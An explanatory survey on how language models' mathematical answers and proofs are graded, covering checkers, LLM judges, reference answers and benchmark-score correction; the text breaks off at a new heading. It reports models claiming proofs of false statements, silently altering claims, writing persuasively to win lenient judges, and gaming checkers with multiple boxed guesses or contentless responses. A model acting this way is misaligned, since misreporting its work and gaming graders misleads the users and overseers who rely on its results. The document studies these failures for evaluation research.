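GPT-5 claimed to prove 28.5% of the false statements, the lowest rate among eleven models. The rate was 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. An LLM judge classified the responses, an easier task than judging university proofs. The judge was told that each statement was false, so it only had to recognise whether the response claimed to prove it. It agreed with human labels on 95% of 240 responses.

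Models accepted false statements more often when they couldn't solve the true version. On the proof problems, GPT-5 did so 20.8% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.2% of the time when it couldn't. The split between solved and unsolved problems is approximate because a small judge model decided which of the original proofs were correct.

Petrov's team also asked Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the true opposite of each false statement. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. The team takes this as evidence that the model follows the user's framing and doesn't sincerely believe the false statement. Trying to prove a statement is weak evidence of knowing that it is true, but the result does show that following the prompt is a poor indicator of truth. Qwen3-4B "proved" the false version of 55.5% of the problems, so it argued both sides of at least 53% of them. Each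 response follows its prompt, so an adherence judge would give both full marks even though they contradict each other.

Judges didn't reliably prefer the truthful response when they had a choice. In one test, a model wrote four responses and then picked the best in a knockout tournament. This lowered the rate of false proofs by 8.4 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 5.3 for Qwen3-4B. Both rates would have been far lower if the models had picked a truthful response whenever one was available. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell much more, by 34.4 points, when the prompt told it to check the statement before proving it, which made refuting a false statement a way of following the prompt.

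The strongest models of late 2026 do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in which models are asked to try to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. A response gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for proving an altered statement without disclosing the change, 2 for admitting to a change or a failure, and 3 for saying that the claim is false. GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved the false statement in its 168 responses to the August edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it couldn't find a proof in the other 91.

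Some recent models are less careful. A model that always gave up would score 66.7%, which no open model beats. Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October edition. Any response that avoids the two lowest grades earns at least two-thirds of the points, so at least 40% of Gemini's responses must have claimed to prove the statement, silently changed it or "repaired" it into something still false.

The drop from GPT-5's 28.5% to GPT-6 Astra's zero is an imperfect measure of progress, because the problems differ and a request to *try* to prove something makes it easier to report failure. But models regularly claimed false proofs on the first edition of BrokenArXiv in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to the top score on that edition.

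### Why a coherent derivation can be wrong

A grader can assess coherence by comparing each step with the few before it, but correctness depends on the premises, every step and whether the last line answers the question. If one step in a twenty-step derivation is false, 95% of the steps are sound but the conclusion has no support. If each of the twenty steps independently has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that they all are is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. When the fault is in a premise, every later step may still follow logically.

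*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. Of 200 students, 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. How many like at least one? A solution finds that 80 like basketball and 60 like chess, then adds them to get 140. The arithmetic is right and the lines read naturally in order, but the sum double-counts the 40 students who like both, so the correct answer is 100. A grader would have to go back to the question to notice the error.

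Samineni's team studied how coherence changes when training rewards only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school word problems. GPT-4o then translated the solutions into formal logic and checked them for four kinds of error: a false premise, a false rule (such as a wrong operation or a missing step), an arithmetic slip, and a final answer in the wrong format. A solution with none of these counted as coherent. Training raised coherence to as much as 96% on problems the model could solve both before and after training. Coherence was about 85% on problems it could solve only after training.

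The paper concludes that training improved local coherence "without necessarily producing valid or correct solutions". This is a sound warning about how to read coherence scores, but it is weaker as an experimental finding, because the team assessed coherence only in solutions with the right answer and counted the rest as incoherent. The data therefore can't show coherence improving in wrong solutions. The same rule gave the untrained model a coherence of 0% on the problems it got wrong, so part of the rise to 85% reflects only the change from wrong answers to right ones.

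GPT-4o's labels were also poor. They matched human labels 57.8% of the time on a test set in which half the solutions had no error, so labelling every solution error-free would have scored about 50%. Every training run rewarded the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show what rewarding coherence itself would do. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes this limit and uses the same small model to compare rewards for the answer, for the steps and for both.

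Samineni and colleagues assume that a valid solution is always coherent, but their error categories contradict this. In one of their examples, a solution correctly gives the total Alice paid for 3,600 acorns as 54,000 and the price of each as 15, but they label it an error because it doesn't write out the division. Grading for coherence can therefore fail a correct solution for being brief, in addition to passing wrong solutions that read smoothly.

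### Would a stricter rubric help?

Gonzalez and colleagues tried to improve the marking with the stricter rubric, which penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, but four model judges then agreed slightly less with the experts. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' fell from 0.69 under the original rubric to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Correlations for Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 fell by 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers call this "rubric insensitivity" and argue that a judge's built-in standard for a good proof overrides its instructions.

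The experiment can't establish that, because the experts never marked to the stricter rubric. Agreement may have changed little because the judges ignored the new rubric, or because it seldom mattered. The marks did move slightly in the intended direction, with Gemini 3.0 Pro's average as a solver falling from 0.957 to 0.926 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.883 to 0.866.

The rubrics may also have been too similar to produce a large effect. For a problem about paths in a graph, both give full marks only to the same proof by induction, with the same central inequality. The stricter version mainly adds a list of forbidden tools and a point about rounding when the number of vertices is odd. A fairer test would have experts mark the proofs using both rubrics, then check whether the judges' marks changed on the same proofs as the experts' marks did.

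So the result is reason to doubt that more detailed instructions will fix a lenient judge, but it doesn't show that the choice of criterion is unimportant. Both rubrics asked for correct mathematics, so we can't tell from them what would happen if a developer replaced a coherence criterion with one about correctness.

### Following instructions and getting the answer

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) scored adherence and correctness on the same problems, which is the most direct way to see how far the two diverge. It used MathIF, a set of 420 problems ranging from grade-school exercises to competition mathematics. Each problem came with one, two or three instructions about the response, such as to avoid commas, write only in lower case or end with a set phrase. A program checked whether the response followed the instructions, and a separate check compared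 the final answer with the known one, so neither score depended on a judge's opinion.

Four of the 23 models show the range.

| Model | Followed every instruction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9% | 32.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 67.6% |

Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between adherence and mathematics scores is about 0.62, so models that follow instructions well tend to be better at mathematics. But adherence can be very misleading about a particular model. In an extreme case, someone choosing by adherence would prefer Qwen3-0.6B to Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which solves more than twice as many problems.

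Adherence and correctness can also move in opposite directions when a developer changes a model. Qwen2.5-7B followed every instruction on 16.0% of the problems before training on mathematical reasoning and on 7.6% after it, while its average accuracy on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 32.8%. Repeating the instructions at the end of the model's reasoning had the reverse effect. For Qwen3-32B, this raised adherence from 43.8% to 59.3%, which would count as a large improvement if only adherence were graded, but lowered correctness from 70.0% to 63.8%.

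Fu and colleagues see a trade-off in which models sacrifice correct answers to follow instructions, or the reverse. Part of their evidence is that, in four models, responses that were right and followed every instruction were rarer than responses that did only one of these. But this can happen without a trade-off when both success rates are low. If Qwen3-0.6B's two scores were independent, about 9% of its responses would succeed at both, 19% would only follow the instructions and 23% would only get the answer right.

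The better evidence is that most models solved fewer problems when the instructions were present. Qwen3-14B, for example, fell from 71.4% to 64.3%. Some of that loss may come from instructions that restrict the working, such as a word limit, or that make the final answer harder for a program to extract. All the models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be better at both solving problems and following instructions, but the two scores would still measure different things.

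### When following the prompt is the right thing to grade

Some instructions are part of the problem, and a proof that breaks them doesn't do what the problem required, though every line may be true. One of the university problems asked for a result about the distribution of primes, and the point was to derive it without the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how many primes there are below a given number. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumed the theorem, which, as an expert wrote, "makes the question pointless". They got 0.25 and 0.5. o3-deep-research tried to avoid the theorem but used an equivalent fact, that the nth prime is roughly n log n, and also got 0.5.

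If a calculus exercise forbids L'Hôpital's rule so that students have to work from the definition of a limit, a grader should check the method as well as the mathematics. Ignoring an instruction about units can make the answer itself wrong. For example, if a question asks for a distance in metres and the distance is 5 kilometres, "5" is wrong. Rules about permitted tools are harder to grade from the solution alone, because a derivation may not show whether the solver used a calculator or looked up the result. The grader would need a log of what the solver did.

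Format can matter in practice, such as when a program has to find the final answer in a box. But a program can usually check the format too, as it did for all of MathIF's instructions. Scoring format separately keeps a misplaced comma from being mistaken for a mathematical error.

A request to prove something is different, because it contains a claim as well as an instruction. If the claim is false, the best response is to say so and show why. BrokenArXiv gives its highest mark to responses that reject the claim. A grader applying the same principle to the spanning-tree problem would give full marks for a valid counterexample, unless the solver went on to "prove" something else that was false.

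## How reliable is a check against a known answer?

When a problem has a known answer, a program can compare final answers and ignore how the solution reads. Such a program rarely passes a wrong answer. More often, it fails a right one, either because it searched the wrong part of the solution or because it couldn't match an unfamiliar way of writing the answer. These mistakes can ruin a benchmark score, though most have simple causes.

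### Finding the final answer

A checker first has to find the answer in a solution that may run to thousands of words. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a typical search for grade-school problems. The program looks for the benchmark's own answer marker, then for an answer in a box, then for the words "the answer is". If it finds none of these, it takes the last number in the text, which can be wrong. For example, if a solution ends "So Ana has 12 apples, 3 more than Ben's 9", the program will extract 9 instead of 12.

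*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ways that rule-based checkers fail, most of which involve extracting the final answer. One solution gives 20 and then corrects it to 25, but a checker that stops at the first match records 20. Another gives two valid values, 5 and 13, but the checker extracts only one. Some checkers require the word "Answer:" and miss a boxed 4 without it.

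One remedy on the list is to count any correct boxed answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would therefore accept a solution that boxes the correct 42 and later boxes 84. But a model could then box several guesses and pass if one of them was right. It is safer to treat the last box as the answer and to tell the model to put all the values in that box when the answer has more than one.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) measured how much these choices matter by scoring the same responses with three checkers. The responses came from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, working on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The prompt asked for a last line starting with "Answer:", but the model had learned in training to put answers in a box, and often did only that. The table gives the model's score under each checker, before and after extra training to write more briefly.

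| Checker | Score before extra training | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for "Answer:" and compares text | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| Also looks for a boxed answer | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| Math-Verify, which compares answers symbolically | 96.35% | 93.00% |

Looking for boxes added 60 points without any change in the responses. Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, added another 18. Most of that gain probably came from symbolic comparison, but some may have come from Math-Verify's different extraction rules. On two editions of the AIME, an American competition whose answers are all whole numbers, Math-Verify added only 2.5 and 1.25 points. Symbolic comparison makes little difference for whole numbers, so these small gains roughly indicate how much the extraction rules contribute.

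The right-hand column shows that the choice of checker can distort the measured effect of training. The extra training hardly changed accuracy, but it appeared to raise it by 66 points or lower it by 3, depending on the checker. The trained model often wrote "Answer:" without a box, and Math-Verify couldn't always read that line. Running a second search for the line recovered 3.23 points, which brings the model to within a point of its accuracy before the extra training.

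### Deciding whether two answers are equal

Once it has an answer, a checker normalises it by removing differences that don't affect its meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs and alternative commands for the same symbol. Then it compares the result with the reference. The simplest method compares the text character by character. A numerical comparison evaluates both answers and accepts a small difference. A symbolic comparison uses algebra software, usually the open-source SymPy, to test whether the two expressions are equivalent, for instance by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result simplifies to zero.

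| Reference | Response | Same text? | Same number? | Symbolically equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2√2 | √8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| [0, 1) | 0 ≤ x < 1 | No | Not a single number | Only with a rule linking the two notations |
| {3, 4, 5} | 5, 3, 4 | No | Not if compared in order | Only if the checker treats both as sets |
| π/4 | 45° | No | No (0.785 against 45) | Only with a rule for converting degrees |

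All five responses are right, at least if the question doesn't ask for a particular form, but a text comparison rejects every one. Comparing the answers numerically or algebraically handles the fraction and the root. The other three need extra rules, each of which somebody has to think of. For an unordered set, the checker also needs to know whether order matters, which the answer alone doesn't show. It should ignore the order of 3, 4 and 5 when they are the sides of a triangle, but not when they are coordinates.

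Normalisation can fail on small formatting differences. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes a case where Math-Verify rejected 1/4 because the response and the reference used different typesetting commands, which print the same fraction at different sizes. A simpler grader accepted it. Both graders rejected "C" as the answer to a multiple-choice question because the reference was "(C)".

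*CWM* (2025), the report on an open model for writing code, describes a more thorough checker. It builds a growing set of equivalent expressions for both the response's answer and the known answer, using text replacements, decimal evaluation and SymPy, and accepts the response if the two sets overlap. It applies the same procedure to the parts of matrices and intervals. The system also runs Math-Verify and accepts the answer if either checker does. This reduces the number of correct answers marked wrong, but a wrong answer passes if either checker mistakenly accepts it.

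Looser comparison can let wrong answers pass. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that accepts any number within one part in ten thousand of the reference. For the four-number maximisation problem, this tolerance reasonably allows 0.809 in place of (1 + √5)/4. But when Xin gave the checker answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, so whole numbers should match exactly. Tolerances make more sense for measured quantities in science.

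Symbolic comparison can also accept a response that hasn't done what the question asked. If a question asks for the factors of x² − 2x + 1, the reference answer is (x − 1)². A response that repeats x² − 2x + 1 is symbolically equal to the reference, so it passes without factoring anything. Similarly, a response of √8 passes when the question was to simplify √8. For such questions, the checker has to test the form of the answer as well as its value.

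### How often rules reject right answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on problems from four collections that developers use for training. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts by comparing each response with the known answer. Two people repeated the comparison on 1,000 responses and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

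At least 98.8% of the answers that each checker accepted were right, but the checkers also rejected many right answers. The crudest of the three, which mostly compares text, had an average true pass rate of 86%, the figure that Huang and colleagues emphasise. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, averaged 92% and 93%. All three did worst on Skywork-OR1, the most challenging collection, where their true pass rates were between 78% and 88%.

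The share of accepted answers that are right gives an idea of the false pass rate, which is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose 60 out of 100 solutions are right and a checker accepts 93% of the right ones, or 55.8. If 99% of the solutions it accepts are right, it also accepts about 0.56 of the 40 wrong ones, so its false pass rate is about 1.4%. By comparison, the best judge of university proofs in Gonzalez and colleagues' tests had a false pass rate of 38%.

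Rule-based checkers also reject more right answers from stronger models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Math-Verify accepted a smaller share of right answers from two models trained to reason at length than from weaker models, because the stronger models solved complex problems whose answers are harder to match. An answer check can therefore understate a strong model's lead.

Xin measured false fails without needing anyone to label responses, by rewriting known answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection must then be a mistake. Across 4,990 answers, the share of rewrites accepted by the four checkers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two settings of Math-Verify accepted the fewest, at 53.8% and 79.9%. For the better of these, which is the default for typeset answers, 93% of the failures involved spaces and punctuation rather than the mathematics.

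Math-Verify may have done worst here and best on MATH-500 because Xin counted every rewrite equally, however rarely models produce it. For example, a model that boxes its answer usually puts the full stop outside the box, where it does no harm. Xin notes that the results don't estimate the effect on any model's score. Xin also tested each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the four tests differed slightly. The results are therefore more useful for finding bugs to fix than for ranking the checkers.

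One of Xin's checkers accepted every rewrite it could process, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites because the software failed to parse the answer. The developer has to decide how to score such answers. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* counts them as wrong in several of its experiments, so the model is marked down when the software fails.

### Adding a model to the check

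Rules can't cover every way of writing an answer, so many developers use a language model to compare answers. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) shows cases where symbolic comparison fails in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and proposes replacing it with a model. More often, developers run the rules first and send only the rejected answers to the model. The rules are right about nearly every answer they accept, so the model is most useful for checking the ones they reject.

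Huang and colleagues also tested this arrangement. These are their results on Skywork-OR1. Qwen2.5-7B is a general model, and general-verifier is a much smaller model that its developers trained to compare answers.

| Checker | Accepted answers that were right | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 97.9% | 88.0% |
| Math-Verify, then Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1% | 90.4% |
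| general-verifier alone | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 98.0% | 97.6% |

With general-verifier as the second stage, the share of right answers that were rejected fell from 12.3% to 2.4%, though slightly more of the accepted answers were wrong. Training for the task mattered more than size, since general-verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-7B has 7 billion. Even small models not trained for the task could do conversions that the rules missed. For example, one converted 45° to π/4 radians.

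Other studies are less favourable to models. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model-based ones tend to accept wrong ones. In one comparison they cite, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model-based checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By contrast, general-verifier's average results on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected imply a false pass rate of only about 2%. Model-based checkers vary so much that a developer needs to test the particular model and prompt.

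*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker was much more important for training when the answers were harder to verify. *StudyBench* (2026), whose answers include equations, intervals and short phrases, is an extreme example of how much such a checker can change a score. The rules accepted 739 of Qwen3-8B's 6,720 answers, and a DeepSeek model accepted another 1,753 that the rules had rejected, which raised Qwen3-8B's score from 11% to 37%.

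*StudyBench* treats all of DeepSeek's acceptances as correct, which overstates how many right answers the rules missed. But even if one in ten of those acceptances was a mistake, the rules would still have missed about two-thirds of the right answers. The benchmark uses both stages to rank models but only the rules as a training reward, where accepting a wrong answer can teach the model something false.

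A developer can also check the second stage by hand. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) sends answers that fail a symbolic comparison to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and takes a majority vote. People also inspect 30% of these cases, and their verdicts serve as the study's ground truth. The simplest option is to avoid hard comparisons. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only problems with whole-number answers in their benchmark, though this excludes a lot of mathematics.

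### What a judge gains from seeing the answer

Many judges read the whole solution and decide whether it is right, instead of only comparing two answers. A reference can help them too. The best-known early test is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 judged answers to mathematics questions. With an ordinary prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 cases. When told to solve the problem itself first, it failed in 6, and when given a reference answer, it failed in 3.

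The reference was GPT-4's own answer rather than a known correct one, and GPT-4 had produced it without seeing the answers it was going to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 solved a problem with those answers in view, it often copied their mistakes, so at least part of the improvement came from having it solve the problem without them. With only 20 cases, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance, but the drop from 14 is harder to attribute to chance.

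Most strong models now reason before they answer, so they get much of this benefit automatically. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on a test of judges that covers more than mathematics. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Giving the non-reasoning judges a reference, a rubric or worked examples generally didn't close the gap. A judge that has the reference answer may still have to work out whether a differently written answer matches it.

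Reasoning helps less when the judge can't solve the problem. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues collected human verdicts on 1,200 model responses, including answers to a new set of business and finance questions. Judges were much worse at grading responses to questions they couldn't answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. Giving them correct references written by people helped a great deal. The small Qwen2.5-7B, given these references, agreed with the human verdicts more closely than GPT-4o did when given references written by models.

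This fits Son and colleagues' finding that judges' marks become less informative as problems get harder, and it suggests that paying an expert once for a correct answer may do more good than paying for a stronger judge on every response. The expert's answer does have to be right, because a judge that follows a wrong reference will fail correct responses and pass any that make the same error.

A good reference doesn't make a judge reliable on difficult problems, because matching a long solution to a complicated answer can still be hard. In μ-MATH, a 2024 test, judges grade language models' solutions to university problems from teaching materials and are given the correct answer to each problem. The best judge had an F1-score of 80%, a measure that drops when a judge passes wrong solutions and when it fails right ones, though today's judges are stronger.

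### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference only helps if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with factual questions by replacing the correct reference with a false one. They told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they were given. Each judge saw some answers that matched the false reference and others that matched the correct one.

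On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded answers with 98.5% accuracy when given the original references, but only 49.8% when each reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type. A judge that ignored the replaced references and relied on its own answers would have got every case wrong. A figure near 50% suggests that GPT-4o often rejected both the answer that matched the new reference, because it was false, and the correct answer, because it didn't match. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that accuracy dropped most for answers that matched the false reference.

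When the judges already believed the false reference, they graded nearly as accurately as with the original, so the problem was the conflict with their beliefs, not the grading procedure. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve it.

Lee and colleagues present this as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, and larger models were not consistently better. Their results for newer models are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four sets of questions. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions with random replacements, but a version that reasons before answering lost only 13.8.

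The numbers would probably differ in mathematics, where a judge can often work out which answer is right, but the same kind of conflict could occur. A judge that puts the maximum in the four-number problem at 3/4 might fail a response of (1 + √5)/4, even if the reference gives that value. Such disagreement would sometimes be useful, because answer keys do contain errors. The safest course is to have the judge apply the reference as given and report any disagreement separately, so that a person can look into it.

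Some model-based checkers have a cruder fault, and accept responses with no mathematical content at all, as *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found.

### Comparing answers and judging arguments

"Graded by an LLM with the reference answer" can describe two different tasks. In one, the model is given the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and checks whether the two answers are equivalent. The prompt that Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o for this task includes the sentence "You do not need to answer the question itself." In the other task, the model checks whether the derivation is right.

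The first task is much easier. GPT-4o's comparisons agreed with people's almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-5.2 Pro, a far stronger model, agreed with experts only 82% of the time when judging university proofs. The problems were different, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the difference in difficulty, but the weaker model's much better result is striking.

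A developer who only needs to know whether the answer is right should therefore leave the derivation out of the prompt. The derivation can't affect whether 45° equals π/4, but it may influence a judge that responds to good writing. The question should stay in, because it may supply information the answers leave out, such as that a bare "45" is an angle in degrees. A model given only the question and the two answers will still pass a right answer reached by bad reasoning, as a rule-based checker would.

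A proof usually has no short answer to extract and compare, but a reference solution can still help. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma et al. (2026) built ProofGrader, which uses reference solutions and marking schemes and combines several verdicts. On a scale up to 7, its marks differed from the experts' by 0.926 on average, and it clearly beat simpler graders. But a reference solution shows only one way to prove the result, so if a student or a model takes another route, the grader has to work out whether each step holds.

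## What does a lenient judge do to benchmark scores and to training?

A benchmark score is the share of a model's solutions that the grader passes. A lenient judge passes some wrong solutions, and simple algebra gives the number. The same algebra describes what a model learns when it is trained with the judge's verdict as its reward.

### From true accuracy to pass rate

Let p be a model's true accuracy, the share of its solutions that are right. The judge passes a share s of the right solutions and a share f of the wrong ones, so

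observed pass rate = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p.

The pass rate rises linearly from f to s as p goes from 0 to 1. A high f therefore gives every model a high pass rate and shrinks the differences between models.

A judge's leniency is easy to miss in its overall pass rate. Experts judged 67.7% of the university proofs correct (p). DeepSeek-V3 passed 87.7% of the correct proofs (s) and 39.6% of the wrong ones (f), which gives 0.877 × 0.677 + 0.396 × 0.323, or 72.2%, the pass rate that Gonzalez and colleagues report. A developer who compared only 72.2% with 67.7% would think the judge nearly as strict as the experts, although it passes about two in five wrong proofs. The two rates are close because most of the proofs were correct, so the judge had few wrong ones to pass.

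Weaker models would have benefited more. At the same rates, a model that is right 30% of the time would score 54%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 68%. Above a true accuracy of about 76%, the judge wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes, so the score understates the model's accuracy, and a perfect model would score 87.7%.

The table shows the formula's results for three judges of university proofs and for a rule-based answer check. As in the previous section's worked example, the check accepts 93% of right answers and 1.4% of wrong ones.

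| Grader | s | f | Score of a model that is right 30% of the time | Score of a model that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91.3% | 38.0% | 54% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.7% | 39.6% | 54% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.5% | 74.8% | 82% | 88% |
| Rule-based answer check | 93% | 1.4% | 29% | 56% |

The answer check preserves 27 points of the 30-point gap between the two models, while the judges preserve between 7 and 16. The comparison is rough because the check grades short answers and the judges grade proofs.

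### How a worse model can come out ahead

The table uses one value of f for both models, but f can differ between them because it depends on how their wrong solutions read as well as on the judge.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and the judge, DeepSeek-V3, passes 39.6% of A's wrong proofs, which gives A a score of 68.5%. Model B is right 55% of the time but writes more persuasively, so the judge passes half of its wrong proofs. B scores 0.877 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 70.7%, and ranks above A. B would tie with A if the judge passed 45% of B's wrong proofs, about five points above the rate for A.

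B is hypothetical, but judges do treat models differently. In tests by Stephan and colleagues, judges usually favoured the stronger model's answer even when only the weaker model was right. This bias exaggerates a stronger model's lead. It could also raise the score of a model that has only learned to write like a stronger one.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge weaker than the models it grades can even reverse their ranking completely. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by its own answers, which are right 80% of the time. Suppose also that each model is right wherever the judge is, and on some other questions too. The judge then passes every wrong answer, because it made the same mistake, and fails every right answer to a question it got wrong. A model with 85% accuracy agrees with the judge on the 80% of questions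 that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong, so it scores 95%. A model with 95% accuracy agrees on 80% plus 5%, so it scores only 85%.

Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the answer key, the ranking of the ten best models of July 2024 changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse.

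A judge that agrees closely with experts can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on a share r of each model's solutions, its errors could all be false passes for one model and all false fails for the other. The two scores would then be off by 1 − r in opposite directions, so 85% agreement could hide a true gap of up to 30 points. Unless something else is known about the errors, a developer would need 99% agreement on both models to be sure of ranking them correctly when they are little more than two points apart.

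### Correcting the score

With s and f in hand, a developer can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f).

For DeepSeek-V3, (0.722 − 0.396) / 0.481 gives 0.678, which matches the experts' 67.7% apart from rounding. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its baselines.

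The correction makes the result noisier. Dividing by s − f multiplies the sampling variance by 1/(s − f)², which is about 4.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 19 for Llama 4 Maverick. If DeepSeek-V3 marks 1,000 proofs and passes 72.2% of them, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for the pass rate and 2.9 for the corrected accuracy. Reducing the second error to 1.4 points would take about 4,300 proofs.

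A bigger difficulty is that experts have to mark some of the same proofs to measure s and f. With 50 wrong proofs, an estimate of f of about 40% would have a standard error of 7 points. For a model that is right 60% of the time, that error alone adds about 6 points of uncertainty to the corrected accuracy.

The experts also have to mark proofs by the model being scored. If the developer measures f on model A's proofs and uses it to correct both scores, A's corrected score is 60%, which is right, but B's is 65%, which is ten points too high. The correction widens the gap between the scores but keeps their order, so B still scores higher even though it is the worse model.

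The correction is useful mainly for proofs, because an expert has to spend time determining whether each one is correct. When the problems have known answers, comparing final answers against them gives p almost directly.

### How much expert marking can a judge save?

For proofs, the natural compromise is to have experts mark a small random sample and the judge mark everything. The simplest way to combine the two sets of marks is to take the judge's pass rate on the full set and subtract the amount by which its pass rate exceeds the experts' on the sample. If the judge passes 72% of the full set, and on the sample it passes 5 percentage points more than the experts do, the estimate is 67%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's bias on average, however large that bias is. The remaining random error depends mostly on the sample size.

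Dorner and colleagues proved that such methods can save at most a fraction ρ² of the expert marking, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This limit holds even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a uniform random sample and an unbiased estimate that uses only the verdicts on each solution.

If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the new model's solutions are, then ρ² can't exceed one half. So the judge saves at most half of the expert marks, however many solutions it reads.

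DeepSeek-V3's marking of university proofs falls outside that condition, since it agreed with the experts on 79% of the proofs and the solvers were right on 67.7%, but the general limit still applies. The squared correlation is (s − f)²·p(1 − p), divided by the observed pass rate times one minus that rate. This comes to 0.25, so the judge could reduce the number of expert marks needed by at most a quarter. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the limit is just under a third.

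The gains on real benchmarks were similarly modest. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the judges never more than doubled the value of the expert marks, except when a leading model of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped a little, but the value still less than doubled for models about as good as the judge.

The limit of one half doesn't apply when judging is much easier than solving, which is usually the case when the judge compares two final answers. GPT-4o agrees with people on that task with a kappa of 0.93. This implies a squared correlation of at least 0.86, so a judge could replace most of the human checking.

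The general limit applies only to unbiased estimates, and Shen and colleagues accept a small bias to reduce random error. Their method looks for the values of p, s and f that make the experts' and the judge's verdicts together most probable, while keeping s and f within ranges that the expert-marked sample supports. For example, if the judge passed 20 of the 50 wrong proofs in the sample, f would be restricted to a 75% credible interval of about 33% to 48%. A larger sample gives a narrower range.

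The tests of this method used toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, not mathematics. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with earlier methods, roughly what 10% more expert marks would achieve. A second version groups the material by the judge's confidence and estimates s and f for each group. It reduced the error by up to 30% compared with the best alternative. Both versions helped most when expert marks were scarce.

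The advantage can disappear with plenty of data. Shen and colleagues treat s and f as fixed at slightly wrong values and show that the resulting bias stays the same size as the data grow, while the saving in random error shrinks. Like the others, this method needs expert marks for each model it scores, or model B's persuasive writing will distort the estimate again.

### What the reward teaches

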